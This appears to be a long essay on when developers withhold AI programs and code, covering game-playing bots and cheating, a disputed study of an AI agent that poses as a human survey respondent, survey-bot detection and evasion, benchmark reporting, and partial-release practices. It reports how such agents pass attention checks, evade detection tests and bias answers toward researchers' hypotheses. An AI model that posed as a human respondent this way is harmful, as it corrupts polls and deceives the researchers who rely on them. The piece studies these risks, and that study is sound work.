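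Poker also differs from programming contests in that general chatbots were still no substitute for a specialized program in early 2026. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, and all of them sometimes misread their own cards. Newer models have come out since, and even the ones in the study might do well against weak human players. But a strong poker program was still worth withholding then, even though anyone could already use a chatbot to do well in programming contests.

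### Mortal

Equim-chan, an independent developer, publicly discussed whether to release Mortal, a program that plays riichi mahjong. In this Japanese game, four players draw and discard tiles to complete a hand. Equim-chan spent almost a year on Mortal and found it stronger than akochan, the older public program, in simulated games. Equim-chan guessed that Mortal was about as good as an early version of Suphx, Microsoft's mahjong program.

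Equim-chan's post in early 2022 also listed reasons for and against releasing the trained model beyond the fear of cheating and the benefit to learners. A deep learning project felt incomplete without its trained model, and other people might use the model to build better reviewing tools. But victims of cheating might blame the developer for "assisting cheaters." Equim-chan expected cheaters to train their own model anyway, and thought they might charge more if nobody else had one. Releasing the model might even hurt their business, though Equim-chan admitted that this idea "sounds a bit dumb."

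Equim-chan considered selling the model, but expected people to pirate it. A reader suggested encrypting the model inside a finished program, and Equim-chan answered that this would only slow down abuse. An online service looked better because the model would never leave the developer's server. But running one takes time and money, and the service would end if Equim-chan lost interest.

A reader called LYJ19950412 objected sharply to the April 2022 compromise of releasing only the code. LYJ19950412 argued that the code was useless to ordinary players, who can't train a model, but would help people who sell cheats, because they can find someone to train one. Equim-chan called this a good point but replied that training from the code alone would still take extra work.

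Equim-chan thought that a cheating bot doesn't need to be especially strong, and doubted that cheat makers would spend several times as much on training to beat 99 percent of people instead of 95 percent. LYJ19950412 disagreed, citing the shops that sold rank on Mahjong Soul, a popular mahjong site. Many of their price lists stopped at the level akochan could reach, and the sellers were hoping for a stronger program so that they could offer the top rank, Celestial.

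Another reader, celie1, thought that bots based on akochan could already reach that level. But if LYJ19950412 described the price lists accurately, a bot's strength matters to people who sell rank, because it limits which ranks they can sell. It matters much less to someone who only wants to beat ordinary opponents. In that case, releasing the model would have done most of its harm near the top of the rankings, where there are the fewest players and rank means the most.

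People can now download trained models of this kind. *Mortal* is in its fourth version, and other people have trained networks for it. One of them, *Mortal-S42*, learned from more than a million games on Tenhou, another mahjong site, as well as high-ranking games from Mahjong Soul. It has about 10.8 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and runs on an ordinary computer. Another, *Mortal V4 582500*, comes with a warning that a platform's terms may restrict automated play and that responsibility lies with users, the people Equim-chan had decided not to trust.

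Neither page gives a release date, but *Mortal-S42* compares its model with two community models whose file names contain the date March 8, 2024. If that date is right, other people had trained models less than two years after Equim-chan published the code. S42 did slightly better in 2,000 games against each, but the differences were small enough to be chance, so the 2024 models were already close to the later one in strength.

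Nobody seems to have compared any of these models with Equim-chan's private one, so they may still be weaker. The withholding kept a usable model from cheaters for at most two years. The delay may have been shorter, because anyone who trained a model to sell would have kept it secret. Publishing the code probably shortened the delay, since these models depend on it.

The delay also affected honest users. They could use Equim-chan's review service from 2022, but in September of that year a reader named Zeks complained that Tenhou had "purged" the site and that everyone now regretted the decision never to release the model. Users with their own copy of the model would not have depended on the site.

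### Nexto

Nexto is a program that plays Rocket League, a video game in which rocket-powered cars try to knock a large ball into a goal. Hobbyists trained it by reinforcement learning, meaning that it improved through practice and rewards. They released it openly but restricted it to offline matches, where people could play against it or watch it play. Someone removed the restriction, and by early 2023 Nexto was playing ranked matches on people's accounts.

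Because the developers had released a finished bot, a cheater didn't need to write a program from pseudocode, collect training data or pay for computing. The only obstacle was the offline restriction, which was part of software that users had on their own machines. One person could remove it and share the result with people who had no technical skill.

Cheaters also have fewer alternatives in Rocket League. Poker and mahjong players have several seconds for each decision, so they can follow a program's advice by hand. A Rocket League player steers, jumps and boosts continuously, so nobody could read out instructions fast enough to help. Cheating with AI requires a bot that controls the car, and few people could have trained a good one themselves. The release therefore probably added more cheating than releasing another poker program would have, though nobody can tell how much from the appearance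 of Nexto alone.

### Chess

Equim-chan asked chess players in a post how Stockfish had affected chess. Stockfish is a free chess program, far stronger than any human, and anyone can download all of it. The reasoning behind the Pluribus decision implies that online chess should be in serious trouble.

A player called Sasy00 answered that Stockfish hadn't destroyed online chess. Sites take reports from players, and staff then decide whether the accused was cheating. Chess.com, one of the largest sites, also has software that looks for cheaters. Sasy00 had played online since about 2014 and had faced well under 50 cheaters. This is one person's impression, and it leaves out any cheaters Sasy00 didn't notice. Still, chess has survived with free engines, and its players have gained a lot from them. Business Insider mentions Magnus Carlsen as one of a generation of prodigies who grew up training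 against computers.

This arrangement may not work for mahjong and poker. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a site can compare each move with an engine's. Another of Equim-chan's readers, herjer, pointed out that mahjong players choose under uncertainty. A good discard can turn out badly, and the best choice may depend on whether the player wants to win the hand or protect their place in the standings. Because hands almost never recur, it's hard to show that a particular choice came from a computer.

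Poker bots are also hard to detect because good strategies involve deliberate randomness. Suppose a bot bets 70 percent of the time in some situation and a typical strong human bets 60 percent. A site can learn almost nothing from a single bet. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the bot), it would need to see about 180 repeats of the same situation. Exact repeats are rare, so sites have to combine weaker evidence from many different hands, and the bot may be winning real money from its opponents in the meantime.

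Chess sites also had no choice but to learn to detect engines, because strong ones were available whether or not any particular developer released another. Their example is a good reason not to assume that releasing a program ruins a game, but a small mahjong site with few staff might struggle to detect cheating programs.

### What the cases can show about cause

Nexto, the released bot, turned up in ranked play. Comparing it with the three withheld programs does not establish that withholding works, because the programs differ in almost every way that could affect the outcome.

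| Program | What the developers released | What a cheater still needed | Could a player follow its advice by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Pseudocode | A skilled programmer and about $144 of computing | Yes |
| ReBeL | Code for Liar's Dice | A poker version and a great deal of computing | Yes |
| Mortal | Code for the program, without the trained model | Game records, suitable settings and training | Yes |
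| Nexto | A working bot | A way around the offline restriction | No |

Poker players can win money directly, while mahjong and Rocket League players mostly compete for rank. Poker had professional bot operators before either Facebook program existed. Any of these differences could matter more than whether a program was released.

Misuse is also easier to trace after a release, because opponents may recognize how a program that everyone can download plays. If somebody rebuilt Pluribus from the pseudocode and used it secretly, their opponents and the original developers probably wouldn't find out. So the lack of known cheating with Pluribus is only weak evidence that nobody has cheated with it.

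Nexto shows that an offline restriction can fail, and the public Mortal models show that withholding a model doesn't prevent others from training one. Estimating how often either happens, or how much cheating a decision prevented, would require counts of cheating from before and after a release, and from a similar platform that the release didn't affect. The poker papers and Equim-chan's post contain no such counts.

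Akochan and Mortal offer the closest thing to a fair comparison, because both play mahjong and the same shops were interested in both. Akochan was public, and people sold bots that seemed to be based on it. Mortal's model was private. In May 2022, LYJ19950412 reported that a bot maker and some of the sellers were cursing Equim-chan for not releasing it and planning to switch to kanachan, another mahjong program then in development, once new graphics cards came out. If that report is accurate, withholding Mortal did hinder the cheaters, but they already had a replacement in mind.

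## What does withholding cost other researchers, and when do journals and conferences allow it?

Developers who keep a program private hinder honest skeptics as well as cheaters. In late 2025, for example, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported that he had built an AI system that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. He withheld part of the code to prevent misuse, and other researchers objected that nobody could independently validate his main claims.

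### What Westwood tested

Many scientists and pollsters buy answers from survey panels, companies that pay registered members to fill in questionnaires. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described a system that could take a member's place. One part has a language model play an invented person with a set age, education, income and home state, and answer each question consistently with its earlier answers. The other part reads the survey page and enters the answers in a way meant to look human.

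Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time. He mostly used OpenAI's o4-mini and tried some of the tasks on other models. He counted 43,800 evaluations in total across 139 questions.

The best-known figure is the system's 99.8 percent pass rate on attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to pick a particular answer. Westwood took 20 of these checks from earlier research and ran each one 300 times, and the system made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials.

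404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* says the AI agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time," which is a much bigger claim than that it passed attention checks. Researchers designed most of those checks to catch careless people and simple bots, so a language model that reads well ought to pass them. The 6,000 trials also cover only 20 questions, so they show very precisely how the agent handled those questions but much less about how it would handle a different kind of check. The agent also gave at least one suspicious result elsewhere. When asked for all 50 state capitals, it got about 75 percent right, which Westwood considered unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

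If such systems get into surveys, they could change poll results. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. For example, if one candidate leads by 20 people, 21 fake answers for the other candidate reverse the result. He put the cost of completing a survey with such a system at about five cents, while respondents are typically paid $1.50.

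Fake respondents could also mislead scientists without anyone intending it. Westwood had the system take part in a well-known experiment on public support for military strikes. It usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis, and its answers favored that hypothesis by 22 percentage points more than the original human answers had.

### What he withheld

In the October 2025 manuscript of the paper, Westwood wrote that the code for his analyses and for generating the survey answers was available on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. He withheld only the scripts that enter the answers into Qualtrics, a widely used survey website, "to prevent misuse," and wrote that nobody needs them to reproduce the study's analytical findings. He invited readers to contact him about access.

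He was right about most of the numbers. The part that enters answers is slow, so Westwood bypassed it and collected the answers for his 300 invented people directly from the language model. So anyone can rerun the attention checks with the public code, as long as OpenAI still offers the same model.

The withheld scripts matter for a different claim, that the system can fill in a live survey page without anyone noticing. Westwood supported this claim with a documented example of a complete run, including screenshots. He also said the system had entered data on pages with a badge for reCAPTCHA, a service that tries to tell people from programs. But the badge shows only that the page used the service, not whether the service found the system suspicious. A skeptic would want to run the scripts a few hundred times and look at what the survey site recorded, which is impossible while the scripts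 are withheld.

### The reply that PNAS rejected

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argued that Westwood had overstated his case. They submitted their letter on February 27, 2026 to PNAS, which had published his study. PNAS rejected it on May 22, and they posted it online unchanged.

One of the five, Andrew Gordon, works for the panel company Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. They disclosed both ties at the top of the letter. Prolific would lose business if scientists decided that online respondents were no longer human, so readers have reason to be careful with the conclusions. But the letter's two main arguments don't depend on trusting anyone at Prolific.

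Rothschild and colleagues complained that Westwood "withholds its code, so the central empirical claims cannot be independently validated." This overstates what was missing from the October manuscript, because Westwood had withheld only the entry scripts. Outsiders can still test the claim that a language model can give coherent answers and pass attention checks. But Rothschild and colleagues have a point if the central claim is that such a system can work unnoticed on a real survey site.

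Their other argument would hold even if Westwood released everything. A person might use a chatbot to help with an answer, or might give an AI agent a link to a survey and have it complete the whole thing. It is much harder for an agent to keep an account on a managed panel and take surveys for months, because Prolific and similar companies keep a history for each member, check devices, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Westwood tested whether a system could complete surveys, but not whether it could join a panel and stay on it.

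Researchers could not answer that question from the entry scripts alone, because it depends on what the panel's staff and software would detect. They would need a trial on a real panel, and an outsider who ran one without permission would be adding fake responses to other people's research.

### Westwood's side, and a detector nobody can test

Westwood had already conceded some of this. He wrote that he was not claiming synthetic respondents dominate online panels, and that an attacker would need both accounts and invitations to the right surveys. He also blamed the panels for some of the uncertainty. He wanted them to disclose how often they recheck members' identities, how many surveys a member may take, and how members perform on quality checks. He argued that researchers should consider a panel high-risk if it won't disclose this information.

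Gordon later led a study of how common AI responses are on the panels, which Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study found that fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool.

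Westwood told Retraction Watch he had declined an invitation to collaborate on it. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify the findings, because the company had not made its detector available to outside researchers. Gordon and his coauthors had made nearly the same objection to Westwood's study.

Prolific may have a good reason for keeping the detector closed, since people who run bots could use it to practice evading detection. But readers then have only the company's own test, in which the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4 percent. That doesn't threaten the main finding, because false alarms would only make AI look more common than it is. Missed bots are a bigger worry, because the 125 surveys came from five agents, each run 25 times,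 and one of the five was Prolific's own. An agent built by somebody else might evade the detector more easily.

Running Westwood's entry scripts against Prolific's detector would be an obvious test of both, but Westwood has withheld the scripts and Prolific has withheld the detector.

### What a new experiment could settle

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) answered much of the practical question without either one. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they put 12 possible tests for AI into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agents, and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven online platforms. PNAS published the results in October 2026.

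The study was much more informative because it included people whom Zhang and colleagues watched in person. More than 16 percent of them failed some of the tests, so a researcher who used those tests online would have mistaken many humans for bots. Zhang and colleagues kept the five tests that people rarely failed and simple AI agents often did. Only 2.4 percent of the verified humans failed any of the five. The rate was 6.0 percent on Prolific, too close to the verified humans' rate to distinguish with samples of this size, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk.

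That is far above the 16 percent in Gordon's study. Gordon's team recruited only people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap, and the two teams used different detectors. Readers can examine Zhang's tests and data for other explanations, but they can't examine Prolific's detector.

Westwood had published the roughly 500-word prompt that tells the model how to behave, and Zhang's team extended it for some of their own agents. The five tests detected every one of these agents when they worked alone. In this case, the part Westwood shared helped other scientists learn how to detect systems like his.

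One agent did pass the tests every time. Its designer knew exactly what they were and could practice on the survey. The agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. Zhang's team concluded that nobody could make money this way. That may not last, because the cost of running AI models has been dropping quickly. The price also wouldn't deter a government that wanted to shift a poll.

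The same result creates a problem for people who want to publish the detectors they build. Zhang's team found that knowing the specific tests was particularly important for evading them, but published their tests anyway. They advise researchers to vary the tests and keep inventing new ones. Publishing the tests lets others check the study but makes the tests less useful over time.

The most effective of the five tests looked at how respondents typed, which is one of the things Westwood's withheld scripts simulate. Only he, or someone he shares the scripts with, can find out whether the scripts would pass that test. Nobody has publicly shown whether an agent could keep an account on a well-run panel, because Zhang's agents took the team's own survey and never had to join a panel. Zhang's team did look into enrollment procedures on the platforms with low failure rates, and thought those procedures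 would probably stop anyone from launching many agents at once.

So the missing scripts hindered survey researchers less than Rothschild and colleagues suggested. Researchers still can't check one part of Westwood's work, but they couldn't have used his code to find out how many respondents are AI, which is what they most needed to know.

### What a missing paragraph can do to a score

Researchers sometimes leave out basic facts about how they ran a test, which can do more damage than withholding a script. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codeforces ratings. The initial release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a reported rating of 2,029, but a later report gave the same version 1,530. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,029 would beat one rated 1,530 about 95 percent of the time.

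Zheng and colleagues suspected that the reports were based on different, undisclosed settings. To see how much settings matter, they collected 37 contests from 2025, with 260 problems. They couldn't get Codeforces' hidden tests, so they had language models write test inputs and ended up with 13,691 test cases. They then rated five models while changing one setting at a time.

One setting is the order in which a researcher submits a model's attempts. Suppose a model writes three programs for a problem and only one is correct. If the researcher submits the correct program first, the model solves the problem with no failed attempts. If the researcher submits it last, the two earlier failures lower the model's rank and rating. In the earlier example of 10,000 opponents rated 1500, falling from rank 1,000 to rank 2,000 lowers the rating from about 1882 to 1741.

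The largest difference due to order was 394 points, for one model in one contest, but the typical effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the best and worst orders differed by about 17 points on average with three attempts per problem and 70 with nine. That is still enough to matter for a benchmark like CodeElo, which allowed eight attempts.

The choice of contests made a bigger difference. Codeforces runs separate contests for stronger and weaker users, from Division 1 down to Division 4. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, where the problems are easiest. A model can score lower on easier problems because the rating depends on rank. In an easy contest many people probably solve almost everything, so missing one problem can drop a model thousands of places.

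Chance also affected the ratings. Zheng's team ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in one run and 1483 in another, a difference of 349 points, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. A reader who sees a rating from only one run can't tell whether the model's ratings are stable or vary widely.

These numbers are rough because the team used only two contests from each division, and tests written by a language model may accept some programs that Codeforces would reject. The largest differences are also the worst cases among many comparisons. The team did not show which setting caused the gap between DeepSeek-R1's two ratings, but they did show that ordinary, unreported choices can produce a gap of that size.

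A team could describe those choices in one paragraph that lists the contests, the number of attempts and their order, and the number of runs. A table of verdicts would let readers recalculate the rating under a different order. Neither would help anyone cheat, so the risk of cheating doesn't justify leaving them out. A team that withholds its submission scaffold still has good reason to publish both.

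### How often other people get the same result

Social scientists have the best recent measurements of how much shared data and code help. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues sampled 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. Even after asking the papers' researchers, they could get the data for only 146. For 37 others, they found the original sources, such as public statistics, and could try to rebuild the data.

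Analysts then tried to reproduce results from 145 papers. A result counted as exactly reproduced if every statistic matched the published one, and as roughly reproduced if the statistics were within 15 percent, or within 0.05 for p-values.

| What the analysts had | Papers tested | Exactly reproduced | Exactly or roughly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
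| Original sources only | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The numbers of papers are fractions because some papers had several results, which the analysts sometimes tested with different materials.

Having the code seems to have helped a lot with exact matches and less with rough ones, since a written description rarely covers every choice in an analysis. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful, which could explain some of the difference, and the middle row covers only about 22 papers. Still, Miske and colleagues also found higher reproducibility in journals that required authors to share data.

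Reproduction rates are even higher at journals that require authors to publish data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project led by the Institute for Replication, covered 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, all from 12 leading journals with this requirement. Independent teams reproduced about 85 percent of the results. The failures involved missing data or code, programs that wouldn't run, or programs that gave different numbers.

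The project's members warn that this may be an upper bound, because they chose journals that enforce their rules. Enforcement seems to matter. In those journals, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59 percent in 2014 to about 90 percent by 2021. At journals that appointed a data editor to check the files, much of the improvement came in the first year.

Access to the code also let the teams try other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data, and 72 percent of the statistically significant results stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. Someone with only the published paper could not have run these analyses, and might never find a coding mistake.

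In 2019, Edward Raff reported that he had tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code, and had succeeded with about 64 percent. This took him a great deal of work. AI tools now write much of the code for such projects, so a missing script is less of an obstacle both to researchers checking a result and to cheaters.

The social science figures cover data and analysis code, which are of little use to a cheater. They are a strong argument against withholding either, but they don't show that science suffers when a researcher publishes both and withholds only a script for entering answers on a live site.

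### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has long encouraged authors to share code but has not required it of all of them. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist on which authors had to state whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. The organizers preferred a "yes" but said "no" was sometimes fine and would not be grounds for rejection.

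That is still roughly the position for ordinary papers. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) strongly encourages authors to submit code, which reviewers must keep confidential. It requires authors to give enough information to reproduce the results, but they can describe the code instead of providing it. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

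The handbook also says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's procedure for reporting it. Authors should also say whether their method could help someone commit fraud, a question that clearly arises for a survey bot and may arise for a poker bot.

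Reviewers who think a paper breaks these rules can send it to an ethics committee. The committee comments on it, the authors may respond, and the ordinary reviewers consider both. The committee can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, even when the science is good.

NeurIPS has stricter rules for benchmark papers, which go to its separate Evaluations and Datasets Track. It requires code at submission if a paper's main contribution is something other people are supposed to run, such as a benchmark suite or a test environment. Reviewers must be able to get the code without personally asking the researchers for it, or the organizers may reject the paper without review. A paper that mainly reports an analysis can omit code if it gives enough detail for reviewers to judge its claims.

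This distinction makes sense, because a benchmark that nobody else can run is of little use to other researchers. But it gives authors who want to withhold something a reason to present a benchmark as an analysis. Doing so may not protect them for long, because the same call for papers requires all accepted papers to make their code and data public by the deadline for the final version, with no exception there for analyses.

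The track does allow gated access to data if it serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records (NeurIPS, 2026). The application process must be open to a large section of the public, give people access quickly, and last for many years. The organizers check whether the gate is necessary and works well. They call gating an exceptional measure, and authors who misuse it risk rejection without review. Authors may also keep some test data private to prevent models from training on it, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution.

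These exceptions cover datasets, but the rules have no matching one for code, so a team whose benchmark depends on a withheld submission scaffold would have to persuade the organizers to make one. An arrangement like CodeElo's, in which researchers email a team member for access, would probably not meet the standard for data either, unless the team could promise quick replies for years. NeurIPS also warns in its hosting guidelines that it may remove an accepted paper from the proceedings if the dataset isn't public by the final deadline.

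### USENIX Security, PLOS Biology and PNAS

Computer security researchers often work with dangerous code. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the field's main conferences, has expected authors to share their artifacts by default and to justify in the paper anything they withhold. Reviewers can then weigh the reason along with the research, and readers can see what is missing, which they often can't when a conference only encourages sharing.

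Some journals have stricter rules. PLOS Biology's *Code Sharing Policy* requires authors to publish all the code needed to replicate their findings, unless specific legal or ethical restrictions prevent it. Editors and reviewers should have the relevant code from submission. A researcher worried about cheating could cite the ethical exception, but would have to explain why it applies to that particular code. A general worry about misuse might not be enough.

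PNAS asks authors to make data, protocols and code available to readers, and to disclose any restrictions when they submit a paper. Westwood disclosed such a restriction in his statement about the Qualtrics scripts, and PNAS published his study. The journal then took about three months to reject the letter in which Rothschild and colleagues complained about the missing code. They don't say what reasons they received, and editors reject letters for many reasons besides disagreeing with them, so other authors can't tell from the rejection how much code PNAS would let them withhold.

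## Which forms of partial release let others check the result?

Westwood withheld the scripts but invited readers to contact him about them. He could also have shown the scripts to an independent reviewer or set a date for publishing them.

Forms of partial release differ in who can check the result and what they can check. Suppose a team rates a model on a contest site and doesn't want to publish its submission scaffold. A skeptic might doubt that the rating follows from the judge's verdicts, that the model solved a particular problem, or that it would do about as well in a new run.

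| Form of release | Does the rating follow from the verdicts? | Did a particular success happen? | Would a new run go about as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public layers, scaffold withheld | Anyone can check | Anyone can check, if the programs are public | Anyone who writes a new scaffold can check |
| Gated access to everything | Approved applicants can check | Approved applicants can check | Approved applicants can check |
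| Marked copies on request | People with a copy can check | People with a copy can check | People with a copy can check |
| Anonymized outcomes and analysis code | Anyone can check | No | No |
| Confidential rerun | The reviewer can check | The reviewer can check | The reviewer can check |
| Delayed release | Anyone, after the delay | Anyone, after the delay | Anyone, if the model is still available |
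| All generated outputs | Anyone, by resubmitting them | Anyone can check | No |
| Hashes of the outputs | No | Only if the team later shows the file | No |

Security researchers often publish results about dangerous code and have worked out several of these arrangements in detail. But a leaked attack can do far more damage than a leaked scaffold, so attacks justify more secrecy. The danger of describing a software flaw also mostly passes once users have installed a fix, while a scaffold stays useful to cheaters as long as the site keeps the same interface.

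### Splitting the package into layers

Agent skills are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that AI agents follow. A malicious one might steal passwords. For *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from public sources to test programs meant to tell them apart.

The public layers of the release contain each skill's origin, label and text, along with the settings and results of the tests. Some sources don't allow others to republish their full packages. For those, the release identifies the exact version used and includes instructions for getting it again, with a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) to confirm that the new copy matches.

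Although most of the skills are malicious, the team published the exact text of all but five. Those five contained sensitive login details, so the team released cleaned versions. Outsiders can therefore repeat nearly all the text-based tests. For example, one detector wrongly flagged 340 of 545 harmless skills from sources it hadn't seen in training, and anyone can rerun it to look for the reason.

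A team with a submission scaffold could publish the code that orders a model's attempts, controls retries, and records the verdicts, and withhold only the part that logs in and submits. Readers could then check the published code for mistakes. A programmer could still write the missing part, so withholding it mainly stops people who need a finished tool.

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a related policy for agents that use websites. Its public files leave out passwords, cookies, recorded browser sessions and unedited request logs, or replace them with hashes and notes. That protects the researchers' accounts, but it wouldn't stop someone from cheating with a different account.

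A layered release takes work to prepare, and later research becomes harder if a private layer disappears. Two of the sources that Wang, Liu and colleagues used had published labels without the malicious skills. The team recovered 236 skills from copies that the original researchers had saved. Another source reported more than 3,000 skills, but the team could get only three.

Readers also need to know what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers who can't publish everything to list the alternatives they offer and the limits that remain.

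### Gated access

Gated access means only approved people get the withheld part. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a common version on a site for sharing AI models and data. Applicants share their username and email address, and the dataset's owner can add questions to the form. Each approval covers one person, not a whole organization.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes 1,554 prompts requesting malicious programs, which other security researchers could use to test whether AI models refuse. Five AI models labeled each prompt as asking for working code or only for information. Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and analysis code but share the prompts only with "bona fide researchers" doing defensive work. Outsiders could recount how often the five models agreed, but would need the prompts to check whether the labels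 were right.

Requiring approval to access the prompts can't prevent much misuse, because every prompt came from an earlier public benchmark. Approval matters more when people can't get the material elsewhere, but an approved person can still copy the files or break the conditions. Young and Moody forbid using the prompts to train models to write malware, but largely depend on users' good faith. CodeElo's token service gives its team more control, because the submission code never leaves the team's system.

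The owner also has to decide who counts as a researcher. SOMAR, an archive of social media data, requires an institutional email address and a lead researcher who is a principal investigator or the equivalent. ICPSR, a large data archive, can sometimes admit journalists and government employees, but self-employed people and others without an institution usually can't get restricted data, according to its *I am not affiliated with an academic or research institution*.

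Archives of private personal information may need to limit access to people affiliated with an institution that can be held responsible for a leak. On ranked platforms, the same rule would shut out some of the best checkers. Equim-chan worked independently, and an outside programmer worked out AlphaCode 2's rating from its submission history. The rule would also let in potential cheaters, since many contestants are students with university email addresses.

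A team could instead ask applicants which claim they want to check and what account they use on the platform. Someone with years of honest contest results would risk their reputation by misusing the code. But this would disadvantage people who have never competed, and somebody would have to read the applications for years.

### Marked copies

Hsu and colleagues put a different marker in each copy of the test cases and answers for EA-Graph. A skeptic who doesn't want to request a copy can build new test cases from the public design and try to replicate the result.

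*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, explains how to look for a marker in a model's answers. The test's marker has 28 characters. A program first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window of 28 characters along the answer and calculates the similarity of each stretch of text *w* to the marker *t*:

similarity = 1 − lev(w, t) / max(|w|, |t|)

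Here lev is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, and the bars denote a string's length. A copy with one wrong character scores 27/28, or about 0.96, so the program can detect a model that has memorized the marker imperfectly.

The same marker appears in the public repository and on every private question, so a model that repeats it may have trained only on the public files. Repeating the marker is evidence of a leak from the private set only if the model's developers never had access to the repository, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

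A marker also can't identify who leaked the file unless each recipient gets a different one and the markers differ enough. If only the last six of the 28 characters varied, any two markers would share at least 22 characters (about 79 percent), and approximate matching could identify the wrong person.

A marker in a submission scaffold could identify someone who posted the code publicly. It wouldn't reveal secret use in a rated round, because the contest site receives only the programs the scaffold submits.

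Few benchmark developers seem to have adopted markers even for test questions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting memorized test answers, reports that the popular benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no markers. It also suggests setting aside a random subset of the questions at the start and giving them only to people who agree not to pass them on. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the reserved ones has probably memorized some answers.

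### Anonymized outcomes and analysis code

Some security researchers can't safely give outsiders the material they tested. For *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI systems attack and repair software, including programs with unfixed flaws. They published anonymized outcomes and the scripts that turn these into the paper's tables. They withheld the software, attack instructions, repairs and logs until the affected developers could deal with the flaws.

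Readers can use the outcomes to check the arithmetic and see how much a result depends on a few cases. In one experiment, repair scores were higher than attack scores by an average of 0.067 points over 15 pairs of runs. But three of those pairs came from one piece of software, where the repair score was higher by a full point, the largest possible gap. Heldt and colleagues report that without those three pairs, attack scores are higher by an average of 0.167 points.

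It's harder to check what an outcome means. In another experiment, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The attacker could win either by breaking in or because the defender's repair stopped the program from working properly. The team reviewed the state of the repair in detail for only five selected rounds, so it warns against treating every win as a successful attack. An outsider would need the code and logs to tell which wins were break-ins.

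Releasing only a table of verdicts also works well for contest sites, because nobody can use the table to cheat. However, readers can't tell whether an entry is wrong.

### Inspection or reruns by a third party

Researchers can also show the withheld part to one person who reports back. *ATM* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI coding agents, lets people request access to its private project records for a named purpose but doesn't promise to approve anyone. Heldt and colleagues offer to help researchers reproduce their whole study, subject to safeguards. They arranged for requests to go through the peer review process while the paper was anonymous.

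The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and has engaged six outside security firms to try to reproduce what the models find. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, leaving about 6 percent unconfirmed.

That kind of checking is slow. The models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' check.

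A contest evaluation would take much less work to check. If the site allowed it, a reviewer could run the scaffold on a few dozen problems in an afternoon, compare the recorded verdicts with those on the site, and publish a short account of what matched. The risk of misuse would barely increase, because only one more person would have the code. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should have no stake in the result.

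A scoring server also allows some checking. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) describes a planned service for a test on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. Licensed users would submit a model's answers and get back a score. This would let them measure a new model's performance but not find badly worded questions or mistakes in the answer key.

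### Delayed release

*BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents handle a queue of proposed code changes. Its developers keep the answers and hidden tests private until the formal evaluation and plan to publish them afterward. Outsiders can then check the results in detail, and the delay makes it much less likely that the tested models learned the answers beforehand.

Delayed release works because the main reason for secrecy ends with the evaluation. A model's solutions to a live contest are also safe to publish once the round is over. The wait can be much longer for software flaws. Only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported had known fixes by early November.

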